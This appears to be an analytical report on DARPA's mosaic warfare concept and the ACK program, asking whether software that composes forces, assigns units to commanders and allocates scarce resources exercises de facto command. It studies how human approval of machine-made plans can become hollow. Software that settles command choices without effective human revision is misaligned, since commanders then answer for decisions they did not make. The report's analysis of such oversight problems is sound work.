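# Whether Machine Control of Military Forces Amounts to De Facto Command

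## How mosaic warfare divides work between commanders and software

Mosaic warfare is a US military concept for fighting with many small units that a commander can combine, split up and recombine at short notice. Its designers describe it as human command with machine control, in which people state what the force should do, and software picks the units, links them and works out how they will do it. This raises the question of whether the software only carries out a commander's decisions or has in practice taken over part of the commanding.

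Mosaic warfare is a concept from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which published its vision for it in August 2017. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) describes in some detail who would decide what. The three wrote the study at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, with DARPA funding, and Patt had earlier been deputy director of the DARPA office behind the concept. The study is therefore the designers' own picture of a force that does not yet exist, and it acknowledges that the benefits are so far "largely theoretical".

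### Kill chains, kill webs and mosaics

A kill chain is the set of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result, together with the units that perform them. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a critical study of US military research funding, describes it as a sequence of intelligence analyses and decisions leading up to a potential strike. By that description, a chain includes judgments as well as radars and missiles, so whoever assembles it also influences who makes those judgments.

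Suppose a navy wants to destroy a missile launcher on a coast. A destroyer can do this alone. Its radar finds the launcher, its officers decide to fire, and its missile hits. If an enemy sinks the destroyer, the navy loses this whole chain. The navy could instead spread these functions over three camera drones, two small ships with officers aboard, and four unmanned boats that carry missiles. If any drone can work with any ship and any boat, the navy has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible chains. If the enemy sinks one of the ships, 12 remain.

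A pool of this kind is a kill web. A US government notice that SAM Daily (2023) reposted draws the same contrast between linear chains, which have a single path, and webs, which have many possible paths. In their wargames, Clark and colleagues score a force's complexity as the natural logarithm of the number of combinations of its sensors, command nodes and weapons. The lone destroyer scores zero and the toy web about 3.2.

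Mosaic warfare adds the ability to recombine units during a mission. In an ordinary kill web, planners choose among the possible chains before the operation starts. In a mosaic force, if the enemy shoots down the drone tracking the launcher, another drone takes its place, or a drone serving as a decoy becomes a sensor. The aim is more to confuse the enemy than to wear it down. An opponent who cannot tell which units belong together, or what they are about to do, will decide slowly and badly.

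To build such a force, Clark and colleagues would break up some of today's large units. A frigate and several unmanned vessels might replace a group of three destroyers, and one fighter directing a cluster of drones and missiles might replace a pair of fighters. Clark and colleagues would keep most of the existing force, partly because big crewed ships last longer on deployment and are more familiar to allies and adversaries. For the mosaic force in their wargames, they assumed a shift of 10 percent of future procurement money, which they say would buy more than $100 billion worth of small units.

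Mosaic warfare needs software because its units can be combined in so many ways. Thirty sensors, ten command nodes and forty weapons make 12,000 possible chains against a single target, and a commander usually has several tasks to cover at once. Clark and colleagues argue that commanders and their staffs would have trouble managing so many pieces by hand, and would lose most of the benefit of having them. Clark went further in *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, a paper for a Japanese defense symposium in December 2021, arguing that staff planning is too slow for such a force and that a hurried staff will fall back on doctrine or habit, which an enemy can predict. If that is right, a commander who distrusts the software cannot do its work by hand, at least at the speed and scale that justify building the force.

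### From task order to course of action

A human commander first works out an overall approach from the strategy and superiors' intent, then enters task orders through a computer interface. In the version Clark and colleagues built for their wargames, each order specified the task's nature, context, place, timing and priority, and the risk the commander would accept. One order might be to destroy a launcher before dawn, with top priority and drone losses acceptable. Another might be to protect a tanker as it passes the coast, with lower priority and very little risk accepted.

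The commander also selects an estimate of the enemy force's size and effectiveness. This human judgment directly affects the plans, and players in the wargames could vary the estimate and watch the proposals change. The software then lists the units it can reach, and the commander chooses which to make available. This gives the commander fairly firm control, because no plan can use a unit, such as a frigate, that the commander has withheld.

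Next the software queries each available unit about what it can contribute. Clark and colleagues call the answers bids, and compare the process to a ride-hailing app, which assigns a trip to a nearby driver with a suitable car. A bid consists of information about the unit, such as its distance from the task, speed, state of repair, equipment and likelihood of success. The software takes the tasks by priority and assigns units according to how well their bids fit the limits in each order. In the example, the launcher strike comes first. If the best jamming drone goes there, the software has to choose the tanker's escort from the remaining units. Units can also propose their own tactics, which would let the central program be simpler.

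The software builds kill chains from the successful bids and tests them in simulation. A detailed physical model that takes minutes to run is too slow for decisions needed within seconds. The designers suggest machine-learning models, which would estimate a plan's chance of success by quickly comparing it with past operations by the same force or similar ones. Nobody can easily trace such a model's prediction back to the data that produced it, so Clark and colleagues treat an explanation as an essential feature. This could be a diagram of the planned movements, the links in each kill chain and the communications the plan needs.

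The software gives the commander one or more courses of action. Each covers all the tasks together and names the units, tactics and movements for each task. The wargame version offered three at a time. Because software can check far more combinations than a staff can, some proposals may look strange to an experienced officer. Proponents of mosaic warfare count this as a strength. They argue that a plan with a lower chance of success on paper than a textbook one might still work better because the enemy would not expect it.

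The commander and staff then review the proposals against the strategy and guidance from superiors. The commander picks one, or changes the task orders and runs the software again. The wargames limited players to those two options, so a player who disliked every plan could not build one by hand. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the time spent on repeated runs could reduce the speed advantage the design is meant to provide.

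Once the commander has chosen a plan, human staffs would send the orders at first, and the software would later take over. The authors also expect commanders to scrutinize plans carefully at first, then accept recommendations more readily as the software builds up a record. After receiving their orders, the units act on their own. If jamming cuts them off, they use their own sensors and predictive models to guess what the others are doing. They report when they finish, when they find the task impossible, or when a condition the commander specified in advance occurs, such as the appearance of an unexpected enemy force. The commander must therefore anticipate which events would warrant a report.

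### How the software sorts units under commanders

So far the example has had one commander and one pool of units. In a real war the enemy would jam communications, and the designers assume that no single headquarters could reach every unit. They call their solution Context-Centric C3, where C3 stands for command, control and communications.

Clark and colleagues would let the available communications determine who commands whom. Armed forces today usually decide the command structure first and then try to build a network that supports it. In mosaic warfare, software identifies which units can communicate with each other and divides the force into cells, each under its own commander. It tries to keep each cell small enough for one person to manage, and it keeps related tasks together because two commanders who cannot consult might set conflicting priorities. It leaves out units that are too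 hard to reach or that the tasks do not require.

Jamming might split the coastal force in two, so that one ship can still reach two of the drones and three of the missile boats, and the other ship can reach the rest. The software would then form two cells, assigning the whole launcher strike to the first and the tanker to the second. The senior officer on each ship, who may be quite junior, would command a small mixed force with hardly any staff. Once the link returned, the programs in the two cells would exchange data so that the cells did not interfere with each other.

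The US military already expects subordinates to use their initiative when they lose contact with their superiors, and calls this mission command. Clark and colleagues think it will fail in a scattered force unless junior officers have software to do the work of the planning staff they lack. They have a point, because a lieutenant with no planners and a dozen unfamiliar machines would probably do whatever the manual says. But under their proposal, the units that rely most on software would also have the fewest people to check it.

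Mosaic warfare also gives the software a part in deciding who commands what, and the study is not quite consistent about how a human approves those decisions. In its general description, the software identifies the forces within reach and narrows them to a manageable number, and the commander selects from that list. In its description of the wargames, each course of action included a command arrangement, which a player approved along with everything else. The second version gives a person a clearer chance to object, but only to the whole course of action.

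### Where the designers draw the line

Clark and colleagues do not think this makes the software a commander. They classify it as narrow AI, meaning AI built for a particular function, here predicting how operations will turn out within the bounds of the commander's task orders. They say a control system would be an example of general AI if it determined what tasks to do, wrote its own task orders and then approved the course of action.

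The line is clear enough at the extremes, but "general AI" is a poor label for it. The term ordinarily means a system with a broad range of abilities, whereas the three items on the study's list are permissions. Someone could configure a simple program to approve its own plans, or limit a very capable one to making suggestions. The study's earlier definition of autonomy suits the purpose better, because it treats autonomy as the way people and machines divide authority, and explicitly not as a property of a machine.

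Their example also combines three permissions and leaves the cases in between unclassified. Software might approve plans for tasks that a human chose, or add its own tasks to a human's list and wait for approval. Most of the disagreement about whether machine control amounts to command concerns these cases. Sending out the orders does not count as crossing the line into command, since they expect the control software to do that eventually.

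### ACK, a working example

DARPA has built software that performs a good part of this process, under a program called Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK). HigherGov's *Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-webs (ACK)* (2018) dates the call for proposals to July 2018. Defence Online (2019) reported in December 2019 that BAE Systems, a defense company, would write software for ACK with Carnegie Mellon University. At the time, operators manually checked which sensors, weapons and communications were free in other parts of the armed forces, and manually coordinated their use.

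DARPA's *ACK*, the program's official page, says that a commander in the middle of an operation has little idea what the other domains (air, land, sea, space and cyber) could offer. Each domain also has its own authorities and missions, so it is hard to tell what it would give up by lending an asset. When there are many options, somebody has to compare them quickly. ACK addresses these problems with a marketplace modeled on online commerce, in which units that need something are consumers, units that can provide it are suppliers, and algorithms match bids with offers. Tim Grayson, who directed the responsible DARPA office, told a conference in June 2020 that the tool would find a "good enough" capability for the job, as C4ISRNET's *A weapon system raises its hand if available under DARPA program* (2020) reported.

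Suppliers in the market may offer an effect without revealing how they will produce it. This protects secret capabilities, which is a good security reason, but a commander could then approve a kill chain knowing what one of its links will achieve and not what that link is. Commanders have long relied on secret help that nobody explained to them. Still, the secrecy limits how closely anyone could examine a proposed plan, however much time they had.

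ACK had its best-known trial between August 31 and early September 2020, in a large Air Force field test of the Advanced Battle Management System, a project to speed up data sharing and decision-making. DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) describes a scenario in which an air commander had to decide quickly how to counter incoming threats. The software analyzed thousands of options, then recommended the assets for the kill chain and a "play", a pattern for commanding and controlling the response. After the selection, ACK sent the play to an incident-management application and a fire-control system, which used automated messages over Link-16, a military data network, to scramble fighters and intercept the cruise missiles. A second DARPA tool, STITCHES, generated the software connections that let old and new systems exchange data.

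This closely matches the 2020 study, with a person choosing the play and software handling the steps before and after. ACK also relayed the chosen play itself, a step that Clark and colleagues reserve for later. But the setting was narrow. Air defense against cruise missiles is fast and has an obvious objective, and ACK did not have to run several competing tasks across a whole theater.

Charles Pope, of the Air Force's public affairs office, reported that a hypervelocity weapon shot down a stand-in for a cruise missile during the wider test. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the test involved dozens of aircraft and more than 60 sensors. These facts show that the connected systems could work together, but they reveal little about the commander's role. DARPA's account omits how many options the commander saw, how long the choice took, and whether anyone rejected a recommendation.

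ACK continued for at least another year. I-Connect007's *DARPA Selected BAE Systems to Advance Autonomy Software for Multi-Domain Mission Planning* (2021) reports that in September 2021 BAE Systems received $6.5 million for a second phase. Seapower's *DARPA Selects BAE Systems to Advance Autonomy Software for Multi-Domain Mission Planning* reports that in the first phase, the company's software tracked the progress of planned tasks during a live exercise and generated ways to fit in new ones. It could add each target to a plan with hundreds of missions in a fraction of a second. The ultimate goal was a full-scale demonstration in a realistic operational setting.

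It is unclear whether that demonstration took place, and no later milestone appears to be public. As of April 2026, DARPA's program page still described ACK in the present tense, gave no end date, and did not mention any military service that had adopted it. DARPA's *Network-Centric Warfare Technology* (2019), a budget document, also requested money for two similar efforts. PROTEUS was a set of tools with which small units in urban combat would compose their own force packages, and Assault Breaker II aimed to replace prescribed kill chains with a kill web. The Air Force has continued to test software for the same kind of work. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes an experiment that combined AI tools from three earlier trials to speed up the kill chain, but it is unclear whether such tools use any of ACK's code.

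## What command, control and de facto command mean

The designers of mosaic warfare give command to people and control to software. Neither word has a settled meaning, so this does not work as a dividing line. In *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), Pigeau and McCann report finding little agreement on what either word meant after a year of reading the literature and interviewing commanders for a Canadian defense research program. NATO's definition of command used the word "control", and its definition of control used ideas from its definition of command. In *Clarifying Command* (2020), Friedman and Garard, two Marine Corps officers, found similar confusion in the US military almost two decades later.

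People who write about command may mean a legal power, a job that commanders do, or a creative act. Usually the same officer has the power, does the job and supplies the creativity, so nobody needs to distinguish the three. They are harder to treat as one thing once a machine takes over part of the work.

### Command as legal authority

The US Congress has listed what command includes for combatant commanders, the senior generals and admirals who run US operations in a region such as Europe or a field such as transport. Under section 164(c) of *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the part of the federal code that covers the military, their command functions are:

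- giving authoritative direction to subordinate forces, including over operations, joint training and logistics
- prescribing the chain of command
- organizing the forces
- employing the forces
- assigning command functions to subordinate commanders
- coordinating and approving parts of administration, support and discipline
- selecting subordinate commanders and staff, suspending subordinates and convening courts-martial

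These are default powers, because the President or the Secretary of Defense can direct otherwise. The first is giving orders. Several others determine who answers to whom, which units belong together, and who holds which powers. Congress wrote that the commander organizes and employs forces "as he considers necessary", which leaves both to one person's judgment. Organizing and employing forces are also the functions closest to what the control software would do, and nobody proposes that it take on others such as convening courts-martial.

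Congress allows the President to appoint only an officer to hold these powers, normally one who has served a full tour in a joint post as a general or admiral. Doing work that resembles command does not give someone these powers. The Secretary of Defense may ask the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, to oversee the combatant commands, but under section 163 this gives the Chairman no command authority. In this sense command is a status, like being a judge, and a program cannot have it no matter what work it does.

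But Congress also provided for commanders who lack the authority their post requires. The Secretary must ensure that each combatant commander has sufficient authority to exercise "effective command", and a commander who finds that authority insufficient must promptly report it. Congress was presumably thinking of rival headquarters rather than software. Still, the provision makes sense only if someone can hold command without being able to exercise it.

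### Command in military doctrine

Section 164 covers a few very senior officers. Doctrine, the military's official guidance on how to operate, is a better source on the junior officers who would lead the small cells of a mosaic force. *Mission Command* (2019) is the U.S. Army's main manual on command. USAREUR-AF's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial draft list from the Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa, still shows it as the current edition.

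The Army defines command in legal terms, as the authority that a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment". Its four elements are authority, responsibility, decision making and leadership. The Army also insists that command is personal, held by an individual rather than a headquarters. Commanders may delegate authority, including to their staff, but they remain accountable for the result.

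Australian doctrine has a similar list, with accountability as a fifth element. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctrine separates what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) from what a commander does (decide and lead). An officer keeps authority until a superior takes it away, but another person or a machine can take over the deciding without any change in the officer's position.

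The meaning of control varies more between doctrines. The US Army defines it as regulating forces to accomplish the mission in line with the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and desired result. Friedman and Garard point out that the Marine Corps treats control as feedback about what an action has achieved, and they would rename the subject "command and feedback". Australian doctrine defines control as limited authority over part of what subordinate organizations do. An Australian officer could therefore take "machine control" to mean that software has some authority over the units, which the designers of mosaic warfare deny.

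The Army's own version gives those designers some support. It calls control more science than art, because control depends on measurable things such as how fast units move, how much they consume and what their weapons can do. Software handles such things well. The Army calls command more art than science, and says it "depends on actions only human beings can perform". But it does not fully separate the two, since it says that control is inherent in command and that deciding how tightly to control a force is a command responsibility.

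It also describes the commander's decisions both narrowly and broadly. In the narrow description, the commander selects the course of action most likely to accomplish the mission and adjusts it as events unfold. A commander who picks one of three machine-made plans does at least the selecting. In the broad description, command includes planning how to employ forces, organizing them and directing them, and commanders use their judgment to set priorities, allocate resources and accept risk. A commander who only picks from a list may have done little of this. But human staffs already do much of this work for commanders, so that alone does not show that anything has gone wrong.

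### Command as creative will

Pigeau and McCann wanted to define command and control without defining each in terms of the other. They began by assuming that only humans command, and gave three reasons. Only humans think flexibly enough to solve unexpected problems in operations, only humans accept responsibility for success or failure, and only humans have the drive to turn a satisfactory performance into an outstanding one.

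Pigeau and McCann define command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission" and control as "those structures and processes devised by command to enable it and to manage risk". Control in this sense includes equipment, weapons, plans, standard procedures, rules of engagement, military law and even the chain of command. People had to invent all of these and must keep changing them as circumstances change, and that work is command.

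Pigeau and McCann turn this into a list of actions, which the table paraphrases.

| Commanding | Controlling |
|---|---|
| Creating new structures and processes when necessary | Monitoring structures and processes once they are running |
| Starting and stopping control, and setting the conditions for doing so | Carrying out procedures that already exist |
| Changing structures and processes when the situation demands it | Adjusting procedures in ways that existing plans provide for |

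Command and control can both involve changing something, but they differ in whether the change was already planned. An officer who loses a drone and sends the replacement named in the plan is controlling. If the plan doesn't cover the loss and the officer puts together a new kill chain, the officer is commanding.

Most acts combine command and control. In Pigeau and McCann's example, a soldier with a rifle commands when deciding when to open fire, and controls when correcting the aim for later shots at the same target. If somebody else tells the soldier exactly when to start and stop, that person commands and the soldier only controls. The soldier still does all the shooting, so who performs the physical action doesn't reliably show who is in command.

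Pigeau and McCann also warn that any control structure, by narrowing a problem until people can work on it, excludes countless other structures that might suit the problem better. A control system contains assumptions about the typical resources, surroundings and enemy, and a more complex system contains more of them. Pigeau and McCann see overcoming these limits as one of command's main jobs. They therefore emphasize creativity, because a commander without it would treat every new problem as a case of an old one.

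They find the same need inside formal planning. A military staff follows a set procedure to reach a decision, which looks like control, but they argue that people must still start the process, devise the possible courses of action and choose the criteria for judging them. In mosaic warfare, the software would devise the courses of action. The next section considers whether that makes it a commander.

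Their account implies that command does not depend on rank. Even the most junior soldier can command, and so can a pilot alone in a fighter with nobody to give orders to. Armed forces use the post of commander to encourage creativity in some people and limit it in others.

### Where the definitions come apart

Suppose a company commander orders a platoon to cross a river by a certain bridge before dawn, and the platoon's lieutenant passes the order to a sergeant word for word. The lieutenant legally commands the platoon, and the sergeant has to obey. In the Army's terms, the lieutenant has authority and responsibility but has made no visible decision. Pigeau and McCann would call this controlling, because an officer who relays an order unchanged adds nothing creative.

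One lieutenant may forward the order without reading it, while another studies the map, considers two other crossings and concludes that the bridge is best. Although the sergeant receives the same words from both, it seems wrong to say that the second lieutenant did no commanding, since the Army counts knowing whether to decide as part of decision making. The same difficulty arises when a commander approves a machine-made plan without changes, because the approval alone does not show how much thought the commander gave it.

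A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with the temperature somebody has set, and turns the heating on or off to reduce the difference. Pigeau and McCann call this cybernetic control, and treat it as one small part of military control. Only the person who sets the temperature exercises command. The thermostat has no legal authority, bears no responsibility and cannot lead anyone, so it is not a commander under any of the three accounts.

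The thermostat in a sense "decides" when to turn the heating on, but this does not trouble anyone, because the setting and the reading together leave only one right answer. The case would be less clear if somebody told a heating system to keep a building comfortable and there was too little fuel to heat every room. The system would have to let some rooms go cold, and the instruction would not determine which ones.

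Now suppose the lieutenant reaches the river, finds the bridge destroyed, and orders the platoon to cross at a ford upstream. Pigeau and McCann count this as commanding, because the lieutenant has interpreted the order and altered it to suit the ground. The Army agrees, and under what it calls disciplined initiative, subordinates are "required, not just permitted" to act when their orders no longer fit the situation. They must stay within the commander's intent, weigh the benefit against the risk of disrupting the wider operation, contact the commander first if there is time, and otherwise report when they can.

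The definitions agree here because the lieutenant has the legal authority, does the job and supplies the creativity, but that agreement depends on the lieutenant's position. If a private who had lost contact with the platoon found the ford and crossed alone, Pigeau and McCann would still call it command, while a lawyer would say the private commanded nobody. If the private then persuaded a few stragglers to follow, he would be influencing other people's actions but would still have no legal command. A person can therefore have authority while deciding little, as with the relayed order, or make decisions without having authority.

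### A working definition of de facto command

*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a paper on AI in the workplace, uses a similar distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who separate formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). A minister who signs whatever the department drafts has formal authority but may have little real authority.

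*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) applies a similar idea to research teams that include AI. Whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives reach the decision maker can shape the decision without any power to approve it. On this account, human approval has substance only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or refer it upward. Both papers are about civilian work, so they offer useful concepts but no evidence about armed forces.

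Command is the lawful authority to direct a military force, along with the choices that go with it. Control is the structures and procedures through which people carry out and adjust a commander's decisions. In this report, de facto command means determining choices that law or doctrine reserves to command, without effective human revision, regardless of who holds the title.

The relevant choices, taken from the legal and doctrinal lists, are setting missions, organizing the force, deciding who commands which part of it, employing it, allocating scarce resources and accepting risk. Settling such a choice means determining what the force will actually do. A suggestion does not settle a choice if a person then considers it and decides.

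Effective revision requires somebody who can see the choice, understand what depends on it, and change it in time. A commander who can do this but leaves a plan unchanged after examining it and finding it good still meets the requirement. In the earlier coastal example, the launcher strike and the tanker's escort may both need the one good jamming drone. If the commander sees that the strike will get the drone, understands the effect on the tanker, and has time to reverse the assignment, the commander has made the choice. If the screen shows only an overall chance of success, the software has settled how much danger the tanker will face, even though the commander approved the plan. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that opaque and changing systems can weaken an operator's understanding and shorten the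 time left to intervene.

A program has more de facto command the more choices it makes that people do not effectively revise, and the more important those choices are. One that picks which of two identical drones flies first has almost none. A program that decides which junior officer will run a strike, while the link to headquarters is down, has much more. There is no natural threshold, and two reasonable officers could weigh the same choices differently.

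Software could come to have de facto command through formal rules or through habit. A headquarters might order that every plan the software proposes takes effect unless someone objects within a minute. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) observes that machine outputs can acquire authority through an organization's rules, although the machine does not hold authority as a person in a post does. Or commanders might stop questioning a system that is usually right. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes how such deference can create a de facto hierarchy.

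The definition also applies to people. If a general signs whatever his staff prepares without reading it, the staff has some de facto command. The term adds little when the person who makes the decisions also has the authority to make them. Friedman and Garard recount that in 1778 American commissioners told the naval officer John Paul Jones to harass the enemy as he judged best. He chose the target, the approach and the method, and raided the English port of Whitehaven. The commissioners could not have revised his plan from where they were, but they had lawfully given him the decision, so he had both formal and de facto command.

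One weakness of this definition is that it depends on what law and doctrine reserve for commanders. If the Army rewrote its manual to assign the organizing of forces to software, some of what now counts as de facto command would no longer count, even though nothing in the field had changed. Doctrine also reserves decisions only weakly, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in their *Joint Electronic Library*, call joint doctrine official advice and put the commander's judgment above it. It is therefore better to keep the list of reserved decisions fixed, using the law and the 2019 manual as they stand, and ask who makes those decisions.

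### Who would reject it

The working definition of "de facto command" describes who or what settles certain choices, which a legal title does not reveal. It does not require lawful authority, which software lacks. This addresses an objection a lawyer could raise, that "de facto command" by software is a contradiction because nobody commands without a lawful appointment. International criminal courts also recognize de facto commanders, but they apply a separate test to people, which is better discussed with the reply that the software is only a staff.

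Friedman and Garard would resist for a different reason. They call command and control a human activity, and treat communications and digital processing as means of carrying it out. This is plainly right about a radio, which passes on what an officer says, but less obviously right about a program that chooses which units to combine, because its output can contain choices that no officer has made.

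Johnson (2022) argues that AI cannot effectively, reliably or safely complement human judgment in command decisions, let alone replace it. If that is correct, it is a strong reason not to give those decisions to software. But it does not show that software never makes them, since even a bad decision can determine what a force does.

The Army's objection would be more serious, because the working definition leaves out half of what the Army means by command. Software that allocates every drone does not lead anyone and is not responsible for what happens. Someone who thinks responsibility is essential to command could reasonably prefer a more modest term, such as "de facto decision making". The word "command" is worth keeping because the choices in question come from the lists of commanders' functions.

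Pigeau and McCann would reject the term, since they hold that only humans command. One of their three reasons, flexible problem solving, depends on what machines can do, and it is less convincing now than it was in 2002. Their argument about responsibility has not weakened, because a more capable program is no more able to accept blame. They do discuss giving authority to automated systems, and they call the result "dangerous command", meaning authority without responsibility. The human commander may meanwhile end up in "ineffectual command", still responsible for what happens but with less power over it.

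They might therefore say that when software settles a command choice, nobody is in command, rather than that the software is. This avoids making a program sound like an officer, but the situation is just as worrying, because the officer who answers for the choice still has not made it.

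## The argument that composing a force is commanding it

Clark and colleagues would let software compose the force but maintain that people would still command it. A critic could reply that composing a force is a large part of commanding it. The argument for this reply has five premises and is reconstructed from several writers, each of whom supports only part of it.

1. Deciding who serves under whom, which forces get which task, in what order and at what risk means making command choices.
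2. In mosaic warfare, software makes these choices first.
3. The commander's orders do not already determine them.
4. Approving the software's plan does not return the choices to the commander.
5. Whoever or whatever in fact makes command choices exercises de facto command.

If all five are true, the software exercises de facto command, whatever its official role.

The argument works only if its premises are true of the same choices. Suppose software arranged the chain of command under close human review but picked missiles for individual targets with no review. People would then revise the choice that clearly belongs to command and leave a minor one unrevised. Critics therefore have to make the argument separately for each choice, and it may succeed for only some of them.

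Premise 3 concerns what the commander does before the software runs, and premise 4 concerns what the commander does afterwards. The software would not have de facto command if the commander's order left room for only one plan, because the commander would have made every choice in advance. The same would be true if the commander wrote a vague order but then made the choices by studying and reworking the plan. A defender of mosaic warfare therefore needs to refute only one of these two premises for any given choice.

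### Who has argued for parts of it

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University come closest to making the whole argument. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, they reject the standard assurance that no machine can use lethal force without human approval. They argue that by the time a person approves or vetoes a strike, algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, which narrows the person's choices. This supports premises 2 and 4. They do not think more approvals would help, because stopping the software at every step would sacrifice its speed.

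Annett and Giordano would resist the conclusion. They propose to translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights inside the software, so that human choices guide every automated one. In effect, they treat premise 3 as something engineers could make false.

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that military power comes increasingly from "the capacity to structure choice". AI can filter information, put options in sequence and speed up commitment. Annett focuses mainly on using AI this way against an enemy, but adds that it leaves less opportunity for political intervention and that command authority increasingly depends on understanding how AI frames options. If software can narrow an enemy's choices, it could presumably narrow its own commander's too.

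Two other sources support premise 4. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?*, published by a Canadian peace research group in spring 2026, compares the commander to a conductor who stays on the podium while the tempo, score and cues increasingly come from elsewhere. Its examples are systems for targeting and tracking the battlefield, so they bear only indirectly on composing forces. Johnson's *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell's more specific point that a system has power over people's "cognitive intake" when it selects what they see without disclosing what it left out. A commander cannot easily revise a choice if the system never showed the alternatives.

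Simonetti and Tripodi's *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (2020) supports premise 2 at most. They use the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model in which people observe, orient, decide and act. They expect automation to transform observing, orienting and acting, but expect deciding to still need a human. They also warn that leaders may treat AI as an all-seeing oracle and stop listening to their staffs.

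Keeping the decision separate in this way may be difficult. Johnson explains that Boyd thought orientation shapes how people observe, decide and act. If software does the orienting, it already influences the decision.

Simonetti and Tripodi mainly fear that humans will command too much. A senior commander with a live picture of the whole battlefield might stop coaching subordinates and start moving them like chess pieces. This fear is compatible with the argument about software, since a general could direct a distant platoon in detail while choosing among options that a program had framed.

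### Matching the software to the statute

Premises 1 and 2 are easiest to test against section 164(c) of *Title 10—Armed Forces*, where Congress listed the command functions of combatant commanders. The table compares each function with the division of work that Clark and colleagues propose.

| Command function | What software would do | What people would do |
|---|---|---|
| Giving authoritative direction | Work out tactics and movements, and eventually send the orders | Write the task orders and choose the plan |
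| Prescribing the chain of command | Divide the force into cells and place units under commanders | Approve the arrangement, possibly only as part of a whole plan |
| Organizing forces | Combine units into force packages and kill chains | Choose which units are available |
| Employing forces | Assign units to tasks and propose how to carry them out | Set the tasks, priorities, timing and acceptable risk |
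| Assigning command functions to subordinate commanders | Determine which cell, and so which officer, gets which group of tasks | Decide what powers those officers may hold |
| Coordinating and approving administration, support and discipline | Take logistics into account when planning | Nearly all of it |
| Selecting and suspending commanders and staff, and convening courts-martial | Nothing | All of it |

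The software would have a part in six of the seven functions, though only a minor one in administration and support. That supports premise 1, but Congress was writing about a few very senior officers, and much of the software's organizing would concern small cells under junior officers. Army doctrine closes most of this gap, since it treats organizing forces, allocating resources and accepting risk as part of command at lower levels too.

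Premise 2 needs more qualification, because commanders, rather than software, would set the priorities and the acceptable risk. In the wargames, players could also say whether they preferred crewed or unmanned forces and how much surveillance a force package should include. The software first works out which units serve under which officer, which units get which task, and who bears the risk that the commander has accepted in general terms.

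The strongest match is the assignment of units to commanders, which falls under both organizing forces and prescribing the chain of command. Today a US joint task force usually has a hierarchy of subordinate commanders for domains such as air, land and sea. Clark and colleagues would replace this with interdependent commanders, each leading a mixed force whose size depends on the tasks and the available communications. The software would form these groups and re-form them as communications changed. People readily call it an act of command when a human reorganizes a force this way.

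A defender might object that the enemy's jamming, rather than the software, determines who can command whom. Jamming removes options, but it often leaves several. If one ship can reach five drones and another can reach three of those five, either ship's officer could command those three. The software would assign them to one officer by keeping each cell to a manageable size and related tasks together.

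The wargames give a better reason for caution. Clark and colleagues gave the mosaic side a human command cell, which devised the strategy, divided the missions or regions among three planning cells, and managed the assignment of large ships and aircraft to them. The game's designers gave each planning cell a third of the small units. The software therefore arranged units only within a structure that people had set up. If real headquarters worked the same way, premise 2 would be true only of the lower levels of a force.

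The statute also makes it hard to give such work to software openly. Congress lets combatant commanders assign command functions, but the only recipients it names are "subordinate commanders". Under section 164(d), these commanders are responsible to the combatant commander, which a program cannot be. Congress also cared who they were, so combatant commanders must normally agree to any officer put in charge of a command directly below them.

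The provision dates from 1986, and Congress presumably did not have software in mind, so the lack of any mention of machines is not quite a ban. But nothing in the section provides for a combatant commander to assign the organizing of forces to a program. The designers therefore have to say either that the software performs no command function or that the commander performs it with the software's help. The first answer is hard to believe because the software's task matches the statute's description of a command function. The second is more plausible, but it depends on the commander really making the choices, which would contradict premises 3 and 4.

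### Whether small pairings add up to command

Much control software does something more modest than rearranging a chain of command. RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025) describes an experiment in which coders spent two weeks building software to "match effectors", or choose the best weapon for a given target. Two vendors alone produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, with error rates comparable to humans'.

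Matching missiles to targets looks like technical work. No theater commander personally chooses a missile for each truck, and an officer who leaves the job to a sergeant has not given up command. The work fits the Army's view of control as more science than art. Individually, these pairings are not command choices, and premise 1 does not cover them.

Individual weapon choices may together amount to a command decision. Suppose a force has 60 long-range missiles and plenty of short-range ones. Against ordinary targets, the long-range missile succeeds 90 percent of the time and the short-range missile 85 percent. A program that picks the weapon most likely to succeed against each target will use a long-range missile every time. After 60 targets it will have destroyed about 54, compared with about 51 if it had used short-range missiles. But it will have no long-range missiles left, and only those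 can reach the enemy's main missile base. The force will have given up its attack on the base for about three extra targets, though nobody decided to make that trade.

Johnson goes further, writing that tactical decisions "invariably have strategic effects". He concludes that confining AI to tactical tasks would do little to limit its effects on strategy. "Invariably" is too strong, because choosing between two identical drones has no strategic effect. Decisions can also have strategic effects without amounting to command. General Charles Krulak coined the term "strategic corporal" for small-unit leaders whose actions can have strategic consequences, even though they do not command the campaign.

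A thousand corporals judge separately, so their habits and mistakes may partly cancel out. One program, however, applies the same scoring rule to every pairing, so any preference in the rule affects the whole force in the same direction. In the missile example, "use the best weapon for each target" works as a policy for allocating a scarce resource, and the Army lists the allocation of scarce resources among command decisions.

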